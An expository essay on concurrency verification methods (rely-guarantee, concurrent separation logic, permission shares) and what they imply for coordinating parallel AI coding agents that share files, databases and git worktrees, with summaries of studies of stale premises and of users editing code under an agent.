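An agent's context resembles the private copy c, except that the model keeps treating what it read as true of the present. In a proof, the programmer replaces each unstable assertion with a weaker one before using it in the next step. Agents usually have no mechanism for doing this. The context contains the definition charge(amount), but it doesn't indicate that the definition is reliable only if the agent's assumptions about everyone else hold.

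The conclusions agent B might draw from its reading differ greatly in how easily someone can make them false. Suppose the repository numbers the versions of each file, and the function charge was in charge.py, at version 41, when B read it.

| Statement | What makes it false |
|---|---|
| The invoice file exists and its tests pass | Someone deletes the file, changes charge, or empties the table of charges during a test |
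| charge.py is at version 41 | Someone saves the file |
| charge.py is at version 41 or later | Nothing, if version numbers only rise |
| Version 41 of charge.py defined charge(amount) | Nothing, if nobody may rewrite old versions |

Weakening "version 41" gives "version 41 or later", just as weakening x = 0 gave x ≥ 0. The last statement is stable under any reasonable rely condition, but it describes the past, and the invoice will call whatever version is there when it runs. The old fact would be enough if Agent B had the invoice call version 41 specifically, as software projects do when they fix a library at a particular release. Otherwise, B needs something that relates version 41 to the version present when the invoice runs.

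### Checking the version before writing

A version check can guarantee that a file still contains what an agent read, but only at the moment the agent writes. The agent reads the file at version 41, composes a new text, and sends it on the condition that the file is still at version 41. The storage system compares the versions and saves the text only if they match. The guarantee holds if version 41 contained what the agent read and if the comparison and the save are one indivisible step. If they were separate steps, another actor could change the file between them.

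Processors provide threads with the same operation on a single variable, called compare-and-swap. Hayes and colleagues use it in a loop that lowers a shared number m to a limit, say 5, while other threads may also be lowering m. Suppose the thread reads 9, but another thread lowers m to 7 before it can write. The swap fails because m is no longer 9, so the thread reads again, gets 7, and this time replaces it with 5. If the other thread had lowered m to 3, the loop would have ended without writing anything. The thread reads m afresh for each attempt, and a failed attempt takes little time, whereas an agent that fails has to generate its text again.

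The usual check detects only changes to the file that the agent is about to write. It stops neither agent in the example, because nobody else has changed the files that either one saves. Agent A's mistake comes from its premise that billing/, a folder it read but did not write to, contains no call to charge.

A check on everything agent A had read would refuse its write at 10:03 if the check covered the whole search. The invoice is a new file, so agent A has no earlier version to compare it with. The system would have to compare versions of the folder, or rerun the search and see whether the result had changed. Because agents read so much, a check this broad would also refuse many writes over changes that don't matter to the task.

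Agent B's write would correctly pass even then, because charge still took one argument at 10:02. Its premise became false a minute later, after agent B had reported success. A check tests a premise when the agent writes, but the invoice depends on the premise holding every month afterwards. Only a promise from the other actors can ensure that it does.

### How often premises go stale

In the failure Khan calls stale generation, one agent reads a value, another agent stores a different value in the same place, and the first agent then commits its own result. Khan ran three workloads with OpenAI's gpt-4o, 100 sessions each, and then ran them again with and without two kinds of protection. One is a commit check, in which the system rejects a result if something the agent read has since changed. The other is locking, which requires an agent to reserve the data before reading it.

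| Workload | First run, no protection | Second run, no protection | Commit check | Locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner writes a plan, then an executor carries it out | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer pass on a ticket | 35% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Khan designed the first and last workloads to be extremes, so the spread of rates shows that the arrangement of the agents matters but doesn't estimate how often the failure happens in practice. Khan also searched public records of multi-agent runs and found no case of the failure among the 600 that the software could interpret. Few of those systems had agents reading and writing the same data, and in most the agents passed messages to one another. Khan found that six of sixteen common ways of arranging agents permit stale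 generation. When the agents ran at the same time, these six produced it in all 20 trials on each of three models, and the other ten never did.

The 3% of sessions that got past the commit check expose a second gap in checking only at the moment of writing. In those sessions the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The triager read the first version, made a decision, and handed over to the engineer without storing anything. The system checked only agents that wrote something, so it never tested whether the triager's premise still held. Khan recommends also checking operations that write nothing. The zeros in the last row need care, because the protected systems achieved them by discarding the reviewer's result in every session.

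A stale premise does harm only if the agent's decision depends on it. Khan tested this by giving an agent the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new one. The reviewer's assessment changed in all 43 cases. The engineer, who could also read the ticket, decided differently in 18 of 33. The editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read, and its result never changed in 100 cases. In all these cases, the agent had read an entry while it was still empty. In a separate test with outdated rather than empty values, the agent assigned a ticket a different priority in 150 of 200 cases. A check that rejects work whenever any value the agent read has changed would therefore also reject much sound work.

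Khan compared sessions in pairs and found that the commit check used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) in the planner workload. In the other workloads, the difference was too small to separate from chance. Locking made the ticket workload 62% more expensive with gpt-4o and 124% more expensive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan then forced more and more conflicts on a smaller model, gpt-4o-mini. The extra token use from the commit check rose in proportion to the share of results it rejected, since each rejection led to about one repeated generation. When the check rejects one result in ten, token use rises by about a tenth.

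### When the code changes under the agent

When a write is refused or a message reports a change, the agent learns only that a premise has failed and still has to work out what follows. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SWE-Touch, a framework in which a simulated user edits the code while an agent is repairing it. Such edits are common, with users having changed the repository in 59% of the real coding sessions in a public collection.

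Tan and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. For each task, another model wrote a small, plausible but wrong edit, about 7 lines long on average. The researchers kept an edit only if it left the bug unrepaired and the edited code still failed the tests after the known correct repair was added. The agent therefore could not succeed by ignoring the edit and finishing its own work. For 8 of the tasks no edit qualified, and the agent received only a message.

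Up to three times during the run, the software applied the edit when the agent read or changed the relevant code. Each time, the agent also received a message from the user mentioning the change. A model wrote these messages in the role of a user who sincerely believes the edit is right. By the third message, the user insisted that the agent stop undoing it.

Nine models took part, with three runs under each condition. The mean share of tasks they solved fell by 7.7 percentage points, from 74.2% to 66.5%. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Tan and colleagues examined the 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of these, the user's conflicting code was still in effect at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other code that was wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected the code in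 one place without making the changes this required elsewhere.

As a control, seven of the models also received helpful edits, which were small steps towards the correct repair. Their mean result changed by 0.1 points with these edits, while it fell by 7.2 with the wrong ones, so interruption alone doesn't explain the losses. In the terms of the proof method, the agents had trouble when a change made their premises false but coped when their premises still held.

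A message announced each edit, so the test measures both whether an agent notices a change and how well it reconciles a known change with its task. Tan and colleagues tried to separate these with four of the models. Messages without edits had little effect. Edits without messages lowered scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points, and adding the messages helped one model slightly and hurt the other three. The comparison used a single run per condition, but it gives no sign that telling an agent about a change is enough.

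The messages also make the 63.3% harder to interpret. An agent that keeps the user's code may have missed the conflict, or it may have seen it and done as the user asked. The benchmark counts both as failures because the tests don't pass. A task specification could settle what the agent should do by stating whether it may overrule a person who edits the same code.

Newer models have appeared since Tan and colleagues published these results in August 2026. The two strongest models in the test had already lost little, but longer tasks were harder for them. On 25 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, where the correct repair changes about 730 lines on average, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT 5.5 from 64% to 56%.

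## Dividing the state: concurrent separation logic

In the proofs so far, the programmer had to check whether other threads could falsify each assertion. An assertion about a thread's own register always passes this check, because no other thread can access the register. Concurrent separation logic extends this to memory. The proof divides the memory into parts and gives one to each thread, so an assertion about a thread's own part needs no stability check.

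Hoare had built a logic for parallel programs on a similar idea in 1972. Threads could use shared variables only inside critical sections, which are stretches of code that one thread at a time may execute, and a reader could check this rule from the program text. This check doesn't work for pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a memory cell. If [x] denotes the cell whose address is in x, then a thread running [x] := 4 conflicts with another running [y] := 5 when x and y hold the same address, and the text usually doesn't show whether they do. As Brookes and O'Hearn recount in *Concurrent Separation Logic*, O'Hearn solved this by stating the division of memory in the assertions.

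### Points-to and the separating conjunction

Assertions in separation logic describe a heap, meaning a collection of memory cells. It may be the whole memory or only a part.

| Assertion | Heaps of which it is true |
|---|---|
| emp | the heap with no cells |
| x ↦ 3 | a heap with exactly one cell, at address x, containing 3 |
| x ↦ – | a heap with exactly one cell, at address x, with any contents |
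| P * Q | a heap that splits into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and Q of the other |

The sign ↦ means "points to", and * is the separating conjunction. An ordinary "and" requires both statements to be true of the same heap, so "x ↦ 3 and y ↦ 3" is true only if x and y are the same address, while "x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3" is true only if they are different. "x ↦ 3 * x ↦ 3" is false of every heap, because one cell can't be in both parts.

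In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) read x ↦ 3 as claiming both that the cell at x contains 3 and that no other thread owns it. Ownership here is a right within the proof, and the running program contains no record of it.

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} also becomes stronger, because it now requires that C touch no cell outside the heap that P describes, except cells that C allocates itself. The triple {x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4} is valid, but the same assignment has no valid triple with the precondition "true", since "true" doesn't ensure that there is a cell at x to write to.

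A proof about a small heap therefore carries over to any larger one. This is the frame rule:

```
{P} C {Q}
--------------------
{P * R} C {Q * R}
```

R describes any other cells, and C leaves them unchanged. R must not mention a program variable that C assigns. With the frame rule, a specification mentions only what its own code uses, so, unlike in rely-guarantee, adding a thread with its own counter doesn't require revising the other threads' specifications.

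O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023) give an example in *Uniqueness is Separation* of how much this shortens a specification. Programs in their language, Cogent, can call C functions, and each function must meet three conditions. It must free every cell it receives and doesn't return, take any new cell it returns from unused memory, and leave all other cells unchanged. A single triple expresses all three, with the cells the function receives in the precondition and the cells it returns in the postcondition.

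### The parallel rule

To combine the proofs of two threads, O'Hearn's logic has this rule:

```
{P1} C1 {Q1}
{P2} C2 {Q2}
-------------------------------
{P1 * P2} C1 ∥ C2 {Q1 * Q2}
```

The parallel rule is sound because each thread touches only the cells its precondition covers, and P1 * P2 ensures that the two preconditions cover different cells. So neither thread can change anything the other's proof depends on.

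For the two assignments above, the precondition "x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3" gives one cell to each thread, and the result is "x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 5". The rule would be unsound with an ordinary "and" in place of *. If one thread ran [x] := 4 and the other did nothing, both could start from x ↦ 3, and the postconditions x ↦ 4 and x ↦ 3 would require the cell to contain both 4 and 3.

A data race occurs when two threads access the same cell at the same time and at least one of them writes. A program with a proof has no data races, because both threads would need x ↦ – in their preconditions, and no heap satisfies x ↦ – * x ↦ –. The basic logic also has no useful proof for some harmless programs, such as two threads that both write 6 to the same cell, or two that only read it. Later versions allow shared reading by dividing ownership into permission shares.

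Ten threads with ten assignments each required 9,900 checks in the method of Owicki and Gries and 300 in rely-guarantee. If the threads use separate cells, the parallel rule of concurrent separation logic requires no interference checks. The programmer only has to show that the starting heap splits into ten separate parts, each satisfying one thread's precondition.

Mergesort is the standard example. To sort the numbers 7, 2, 9, 4, the program sorts the left half and the right half in parallel, which gives 2, 7 and 4, 9, and then merges them. The sorting procedure is specified as it would be for a single thread, starting with an array segment and ending with that segment sorted. Since the whole array is "left half * right half", the parallel rule applies. O'Hearn (2009), a tutorial also called *Concurrent Separation Logic*, uses the same program to compare other methods. A rely-guarantee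 specification must also state that no other thread touches the procedure's segment and that the procedure touches no other segment. Hoare's 1972 logic does not allow the program, because it treats an assignment to one element as an assignment to the whole array.

### Memory that a lock protects

Threads that share nothing can't cooperate. For cells that several threads use, the programmer chooses a lock and a resource invariant J, which describes the cells and what must be true of them whenever nobody holds the lock. The rule for a critical section is:

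```
{P * J} C {Q * J}
------------------------------------------------
{P} acquire the lock; C; release the lock {Q}
```

When a thread acquires the lock, it gains the cells that J describes, and its proof may assume that J holds. While it holds the lock, it can make J false, because no other thread may access those cells. Before releasing the lock, it must make J true again and give up the cells. The program must establish J before the threads start.

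Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain the rule with a function that adds 1 to a shared counter. J is "count ↦ v for some v". The addition still takes the three steps of the lost update, but the thread owns the cell throughout, so the proof can treat the steps as if the thread ran alone.

The lock needs a proof as well. It is a cell l that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a thread has it, and no thread can own l, because several may try to take the lock at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich give it an invariant that is true at every moment, which amounts to this:

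```
(l ↦ 0 * J)   or   l ↦ 1
```

To take the lock, a thread runs one indivisible instruction that stores 1 in l and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, J's cells were in the invariant, and the thread takes ownership of them. If the old value was 1, there was nothing to take, and the thread tries again. To release the lock, the thread stores 0 and must put J back so that the invariant remains true.

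The test database that agents A and B share could work the same way. Let a lock protect the table of charges, and let J state that the table is empty. Agent B's test takes the lock, enters its three charges, checks their total, deletes them and releases the lock. Agent A's tests then find the table empty and have no reason to empty it. This works only if everyone who uses the table takes the lock first. In a verified program, every thread is proved to do so, but a developer who opens the database by hand may not, so agent B's test can still fail.

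### Ownership transfer

The critical-section rule allows Q to describe different cells from P, so one thread can leave a cell with the lock and another can pick it up. Brookes and O'Hearn illustrate this with a buffer that holds one pointer. It has a variable c for the address and a variable full, which is false at the start. Thread 1 allocates a cell and puts its address into the buffer. Thread 2 takes the address out, uses the cell and frees it.

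```
Thread 1                              Thread 2

x := address of a new cell            when full, under the lock:
when not full, under the lock:            y := c;  full := false
    c := x;  full := true             use [y]
                                      free the cell at y
```

The resource invariant is

```
(full and c ↦ –)   or   (not full and emp)
```

In words, the lock owns the cell at c when the buffer is full and owns no cells when it is empty. The proof then assigns ownership of the cell as follows.

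| Moment | Thread 1 owns | The lock owns | Thread 2 owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Thread 1 has allocated the cell | the cell | nothing | nothing |
| Thread 1 has filled the buffer | nothing | the cell | nothing |
| Thread 2 has emptied the buffer | nothing | nothing | the cell |
| Thread 2 has freed the cell | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The transfer happens when thread 1 releases the lock. After c := x and full := true, thread 1 owns the cell at c. To release the lock it must supply J, which includes that cell because full is true, so it is left with emp. The variable x still holds the address, but if the programmer adds a line at the end of thread 1 that frees the cell at x, the proof fails, because freeing a cell requires x ↦ – and thread 1 has only emp. With that line, both threads could free the same cell.

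Both threads use the cell outside any critical section, thread 1 before the transfer and thread 2 after it. Brookes and O'Hearn call this "daring concurrency". Its safety depends on the state dividing, at any time, into the parts that each thread owns and the parts that each lock owns, which O'Hearn named the Separation Property. The verification tool Smallfoot can check the threads automatically once a person has written the invariant and the specifications of the two buffer operations.

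### The counter

Ownership prevents interference, but it doesn't by itself show what the threads achieve together. For example, if a lock protects the cell at x, which starts at 0, and two threads each add 1 to it, ownership alone doesn't show that the result is 2.

Suppose J is "x ↦ n for some number n". When thread 1 acquires the lock, the cell contains some n, and after the addition it contains n + 1. When the thread releases the lock, it has to give the cell back, and J records only that the cell contains some number. Thread 2's proof is the same. At the end we know only that the cell contains a number, as we did at the start. In Wickerson's version, J also requires the number to be at least 0, and that is all the proof can show about the result.

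The solution resembles the one in rely-guarantee. Auxiliary variables a and b start at 0 and record how much each thread has added, and J becomes x ↦ a + b. The proof of thread 1 is:

```
{a = 0}
acquire the lock
{a = 0 and x ↦ a + b}
[x] := [x] + 1
{a = 0 and x ↦ a + b + 1}
a := 1
{a = 1 and x ↦ a + b}
release the lock
{a = 1}
```

Thread 2 does the same with b. Here is a run in which thread 2 goes first.

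| Step | x contains | a | b | Is J true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Thread 2 adds 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no, but thread 2 holds the lock |
| Thread 2 sets b | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Thread 1 adds 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no, but thread 1 holds the lock |
| Thread 1 sets a | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Once both threads have finished, a = 1 and b = 1, so J gives x ↦ 2. Thread 2 also uses J, which mentions a, so the proof must ensure that a = 0 stays true while thread 1 waits for the lock. Thread 1 therefore keeps half the ownership of a, and the lock has the other half. Either half is enough to read a, but writing to it requires both, so only thread 1 can change a, and only while it holds the lock.

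With three threads, J has to be x ↦ a + b + c, and the programmer must redo the proof of the first two threads. Ley-Wild and Nanevski, in *Subjective Auxiliary State for Coarse-Grained Concurrency*, avoid this by giving each thread two quantities, its own contribution and the total contribution of the others. If three threads have added 1, 2 and 4, so that x contains 7, the first thread's quantities are 1 and 6.

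| Thread | Its own contribution | Everyone else's | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The sum of the threads' contributions is the same for every thread, so J can state that x contains it without naming any thread. The specification of "add n" is that the thread's own contribution rises by n. The other threads' contributions can change at any time except while the thread holds the lock. The same proof works for any number of threads, even if that number isn't known until the program runs. Someone writing a task for an agent likewise doesn't know how many other agents will be running.

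### Precise invariants

O'Hearn could explain why the logic ought to be sound, but he spent several months in 2001 and 2002 failing to prove it. Ownership transfer made the proof difficult because it changes the division of memory while the program runs. He then asked Stephen Brookes, whose proof appeared in 2007 alongside the full version of O'Hearn's paper, "Resources, Concurrency and Local Reasoning". Brookes described each thread by the sequences of actions it can take and treated any data race as a catastrophic error. His main step was to show that every interleaved run of a race-free program splits into separate runs of its threads, which affect one another only through the locks.

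The proof has a condition, which John Reynolds had shown to be necessary. His example was a program C that acquires a lock, does nothing and releases it. Let J be "true", which holds of every heap, and let the thread own one cell, x ↦ –.

1. Inside the critical section, the thread's cell and J's cells together form a heap of which "true" holds. The thread may release all of it as J and keep nothing. So {x ↦ –} C {emp}.
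2. A thread that starts with nothing may also end with nothing, so {emp} C {emp}. The frame rule adds the cell on both sides, which gives {x ↦ –} C {x ↦ –}.
3. Hoare logic usually includes a conjunction rule, by which two postconditions proved from the same precondition hold together. So C ends in a heap that both is empty and contains a cell.

No such heap exists, so the logic would prove that C never finishes, although C does nothing and finishes at once. The proof goes wrong because "true" doesn't determine which cells belong to the lock, so step 1 could assign the cell to the lock and step 2 could leave it with the thread.

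Brookes therefore required every resource invariant to be precise, meaning that in any heap at most one part satisfies it. The buffer's invariant is precise because the value of full determines whether the lock owns the cell at c or nothing. "x ↦ – or y ↦ –" is not precise, since in a heap with both cells, either cell alone satisfies it. Similar ambiguity can arise when a person assigns work to an agent. If the task gives agent B "the billing files", and the invoice code uses a helper file from another folder, two readers may disagree about whether B owns the helper.

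The alternative is to give up the conjunction rule. Gotsman, Berdine and Cook (2011) note in *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic* that automatic tools often produce imprecise invariants. Nobody had known whether the logic without that rule was sound for such invariants. Gotsman and colleagues proved that it is, as did Vafeiadis (2011) in *Concurrent separation logic and operational semantics*. Vafeiadis's proof also has a computer-checked version.

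### What can stand in for a memory cell

Separation logic can be used for kinds of state other than memory. In 2007, Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang worked out what it requires, and Vafeiadis gives the conditions in a general form. There must be a way of combining two pieces of state into one. The order of combining must not matter, there must be an empty piece, and some combinations must be impossible, such as two copies of the same memory cell. The commands must also be local. If a command runs without error on one piece, then when more state is present it must still run without error, have only effects it could have had on the piece alone, and leave the added state unchanged.

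Locality limits how finely one can divide the state. Suppose agents A and B shared the table of charges by owning rows instead of the whole table. If agent B's test adds up only its own three rows, the test is local to those rows. If it adds up the entire table, its result changes when anyone else inserts a row, so agent B must own the whole table to run it. Agent A's command empties the table, so it needs the whole table in any case.

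Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, at the level of processor instructions, where a thread can own a register just as it can own a memory cell. Any number of threads can hold the kernel's code at once, because no thread may write to it. The two researchers designed the approach, and agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the proofs, which are about 1.6 million lines long. The work took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. By comparison, Brookes and O'Hearn report that a verification of key modules in a commercial kernel, published in 2016, took five and a half person-years.

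Treating each path in a file system as a cell, with /opt/widget as an address and the file as its contents, works badly, as Gardner, Ntzik and Wright explain in *Local Reasoning about POSIX File Systems* (2014). Renaming a directory changes the path of everything beneath it, so the command would have to own and update a cell for every file and folder inside. Describing the whole tree at once is no better. A directory can't move into one of its own subdirectories, so the specification of one rename needs a check on the two paths, and a sequence of two renames already needs three such checks.

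Gardner and colleagues instead use a piece of the directory tree as the cell. The proof cuts out a subtree and leaves a placeholder where it was. The cell contains the subtree and a path promise, which states where in the tree the placeholder is. To remove the empty directory /D/A with the command rmdir, the proof cuts out A, with the promise that the placeholder is at the end of the path /D. The rule for rmdir is then short. The cell contains an empty directory named A before the command and nothing afterwards. Finally, the proof puts the emptied piece back into the tree.

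The promise limits whoever owns the rest of the tree, since renaming D would make it false. It serves as a rely condition inside a logic of ownership. An agent that owns the folder billing/ needs the same kind of promise, because it owns everything in the folder but depends on others not to change the folder's path.

Gardner and colleagues used their logic to prove that a software installer either installs the program or leaves the file system unchanged. The logic covers sequential programs and threads that work in separate parts of the directory tree. It handles only simple paths, without ".." or symbolic links (files that redirect to another path). A year later, Ntzik and Gardner's *Reasoning about the POSIX File System* added support for both. Both are harder to handle because they allow a path to pass through the directories that a command is changing.

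A lock controls access to a memory cell, but any program on the computer can reach a file by its name. *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems* (Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and colleagues, 2018) therefore makes specifications conditional on an invariant about the surrounding programs. One of its examples is the lock file, whose existence signals that a resource is in use, so the protection is lost if another program deletes the file.

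Robots can divide physical space. *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020) uses a separating conjunction to let one group of robots move and exchange messages independently of another. A cart and one robot arm can coordinate without synchronising with a second arm working elsewhere. Two arms may also use the same space at different times. The conjunction alone doesn't establish that the robots stay apart, so the paper uses a separate proof system of assumptions and guarantees about their movements. Without the separating conjunction, verification timed out on the more complex examples.

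### Which method is shorter

In Wickerson's comparison, the invariant J in concurrent separation logic takes the place of R and G in rely-guarantee. The programmer assumes that every change by another thread preserves J and shows that every change by C does too. An invariant is thus a special kind of relation that allows any change from one state satisfying J to another.

Invariants are therefore weak at describing how a value may change. Vafeiadis's example is a variable x that may rise but never fall, so a thread that reads x twice should find the second value at least as large as the first. The relation x' ≥ x expresses this directly. No invariant about x alone can express it. For example, "x ≥ 0" permits a change from 5 to 3. The proof needs an auxiliary variable that records the first value read, and an invariant that x is never below it. The parallel array search needs the same kind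 of relation, y' ≤ y.

Rely-guarantee is weaker than separation logic at expressing that something is private. If other threads guarantee only that they won't write to a cell, they can still read it, so a thread can't safely free the cell without coordinating with them. Ownership in separation logic prevents other threads from both reading and writing the cell.

| Problem | Concurrent separation logic | Rely-guarantee |
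|---|---|---|
| Two threads sort separate halves of an array | the ordinary specification | also a rely and a guarantee about the halves |
| One thread passes a cell to another, which frees it | one invariant | relations over the whole memory that track who may use the cell |
| Two threads search an array and publish what they find | auxiliary variables that record the values read | two short relations |
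| One thread adds 1 to a counter, another adds 2 | two auxiliary variables | relations that list the possible changes |
| Two threads each add 1 to a counter | two auxiliary variables | two auxiliary variables |

Concurrent separation logic needs less writing when only one thread uses each piece of state at a time, even if the state passes from one thread to another. Rely-guarantee needs less when several threads use the same state at once and each changes it in a limited way. Many programs contain both situations, and some logics combine the two methods to handle them.

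In the invented example, too, agent B's invoice file is new, no other agent's task involves writing to it, and "agent B owns this file" fully specifies how others should treat it. The function `charge` can't have a single owner, because agent A must change it while agent B's code depends on it.

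## Read permissions, and why separate writes are not enough

Several actors can depend on `charge` at once if each owns part of it, as when thread 1 and the lock each held half of the variable a in the proof of the shared counter. Such a fraction of ownership is called a permission share. Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues worked out the rules for shares in *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic* (2005), building on Boyland's idea of attaching a fraction to each memory location.

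### Shares of a cell

A share is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. The assertion x ↦(1/2) 7 means that the heap has one cell, at address x, that the cell contains 7, and that the thread has a half share of it. The earlier x ↦ 7 is the same as x ↦(1) 7. A thread that allocates a cell gets the whole share. A thread can read a cell if it has any share of it, but it needs the whole share to write to the cell or free it.

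A thread can split its share and put it back together:

```
x ↦(s + t) v    is equivalent to    x ↦(s) v * x ↦(t) v

where s and t are greater than 0 and s + t is at most 1
```

The two parts of a separating conjunction may now have a cell in common if they agree on its contents and their shares of it add up to at most 1. So "x ↦(1) 7 * x ↦(1/2) 7" is false of every heap because the shares add up to 1.5, and "x ↦(1/2) 7 * x ↦(1/2) 8" is false because the parts disagree about the contents.

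Bornat and colleagues give a short program in which two threads read the same cell at the same time:

```
{emp}
x := address of a new cell
{x ↦(1) –}
[x] := 7
{x ↦(1) 7}
{x ↦(1/2) 7 * x ↦(1/2) 7}

Thread 1                        Thread 2
{x ↦(1/2) 7}                    {x ↦(1/2) 7}
y := [x] - 1                    z := [x] + 1
{x ↦(1/2) 7 and y = 6}          {x ↦(1/2) 7 and z = 8}

{x ↦(1/2) 7 * x ↦(1/2) 7, and y = 6 and z = 8}
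{x ↦(1) 7, and y = 6 and z = 8}
free the cell at x
{emp, and y = 6 and z = 8}
```

A thread with a 0.1 share can do as much as one with a 0.9 share. The fractions are used to track whether all the shares have been returned. The last command frees the cell, which requires the whole share, so the proof works only if both threads have given back their halves. If one had kept its half, the program could have freed the cell while that thread was still reading it.

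A thread with a half share can't change the cell, even indirectly. Suppose a sequential command C had half of the cell at address 10 and managed to raise its contents:

```
{10 ↦(1/2) N} C {10 ↦(1/2) N + 1}
```

The frame rule lets us add the other half, unchanged, on both sides:

```
{10 ↦(1/2) N * 10 ↦(1/2) N} C {10 ↦(1/2) N * 10 ↦(1/2) N + 1}
```

No heap satisfies this postcondition, because the halves disagree, so C could never finish when both halves are present. But a sequential command that finishes with little memory also finishes with more, so no sequential C can exist. In a concurrent program, C might get the missing half from a lock. A programmer who wants to rule this out can hold back part of the share when calling C.

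The assertion "x contains 7" is therefore stable for anyone who holds a share of x, with no rely condition, because nobody else can collect the full permission needed to write to x.

Fractions suit programs that divide a cell between threads and later rejoin the pieces. Bornat and colleagues add a second system, counting permissions, for readers that come and go in any order. One holder keeps the cell's source permission and a count of the read permissions still outstanding, and can write to the cell only when that count is 0. Their example is a program that allows either many readers or one writer at a time. The first reader to arrive takes the write lock, and the last to leave releases it.

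Unlike full ownership, half shares don't guarantee that separate assertions describe different cells. In "x ↦(1/2) 3 * y ↦(1/2) 3", x and y may be equal, with both halves belonging to one cell. A tree described with half shares may therefore contain the same node twice. *Compositional Verification in Concurrent Separation Logic with Permissions Regions* (Le, 2025) keeps a separate record of which pieces are disjoint, so that a verification tool can recover this information after the threads rejoin. Le tried the tool on ten concurrent programs.

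### A share of the signature

We can treat the signature of `charge`, meaning its name and the arguments it takes, as a cell. Agent B's work depends on the signature, so B needs a share of it from 10:00, when it reads payments/. Agent A must change the signature, so A needs all of it. While B holds a share, however small, A can't make the change. Either A waits for B, or B waits for A and writes the invoice for the new signature.

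B's share can't lapse when B reports success at 10:02, because the invoice code calls `charge` every month. The share has to stay with that code, and each of the four older calls needs one too. To change the signature, agent A must collect a share from every caller by correcting its call. Suppose the repository counts the shares. At 10:03 the count would be five, but agent A's search found only four calls because it ran before B saved the new one. The difference would show that another caller exists.

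This works only if everyone who writes a call takes a share, and repositories don't normally record shares. But a count of shares also includes callers that someone is still writing, while a search finds only those visible when it runs.

### Dividing only the writes

In concurrent separation logic, a thread's precondition has to cover the cells the thread reads as well as those it writes. A common shortcut is to divide only the writes and let every thread read everything.

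Let the cells at x and y both contain 0. Thread 1 runs [y] := [x] + 1 and thread 2 runs [x] := [y] + 1, so each cell has exactly one writer.

| Order | x at the end | y at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Thread 1, then thread 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Thread 2, then thread 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both read before either writes | 1 | 1 |

Running the threads one after the other, in either order, can't give the last result. Database researchers call this write skew. Thread 1 needs full permission on y and a share of the permission on x, and thread 2 needs full permission on x and a share of the permission on y. The permissions on each cell add up to more than 1, so no heap satisfies the separating conjunction of the two preconditions, and the parallel rule doesn't apply.

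Current advice for running several coding agents mostly concerns writes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends dividing the work so that each agent owns different files and none overwrites another's. For work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session, or helper agents that report to one session. Teams can also mark one task as dependent on another. The advice therefore allows for cases where separate files are not enough, but it leaves the user to find the dependencies.

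Another common measure is the git worktree. Git is the system most programmers use to record versions of their code, and a worktree is an additional working copy of a repository, with its own files. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, separate worktrees ensure that parallel sessions never edit the same files. Agents in a Claude Code team don't get separate worktrees, so the guide tells users to divide the files among the agents instead.

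Partitioning the files in one working copy among agents can fail even for writes, because the agents share one git staging area, called the index. The command "git add" puts a file into the index, and "git commit" records what the index contains. If one agent adds a file and another agent commits before the first one does, that commit includes the first agent's file.

Mikhalev's *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (2026) measured this with two scripts that made commits at the same time. Each script wrote new files only in its own folder and retried up to ten times when git reported that the index was locked.

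| | No pause, 400 attempts | 200 ms pause between add and commit, 400 attempts | No pause, 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Files that ended up in no commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each script had its own worktree, every attempt produced a commit, and no commit contained the other script's file. This is one practitioner's test, and scripts that commit as fast as they can collide more often than agents that spend minutes between commits. But a 200-millisecond pause between adding and committing made the problem much worse, and an agent that adds files in one tool call and commits in the next usually pauses for longer than that.

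### What worktrees leave shared

A worktree doesn't isolate anything outside the repository. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) lists development databases, staging environments (shared copies of a system for trying out changes) and cloud accounts. In the invented example, agent A's tests would still empty the table of charges while agent B's test was using it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which two agents each deleted and recreated the directory /tmp/t1 for their own test data. Dividing the source files between agents doesn't reveal either overlap, because a list of source files doesn't include the database or the directory.

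Interfaces between modules stay shared as well. In a worktree, an agent's copy of `charge` doesn't change while the agent works, so what the agent has read stays true of that copy, but the copy may no longer match the code it will eventually run with. Databases have the same problem when each transaction reads from a fixed snapshot. Zheng and colleagues cite write skew as the reason a read followed by a separate write is unsafe there.

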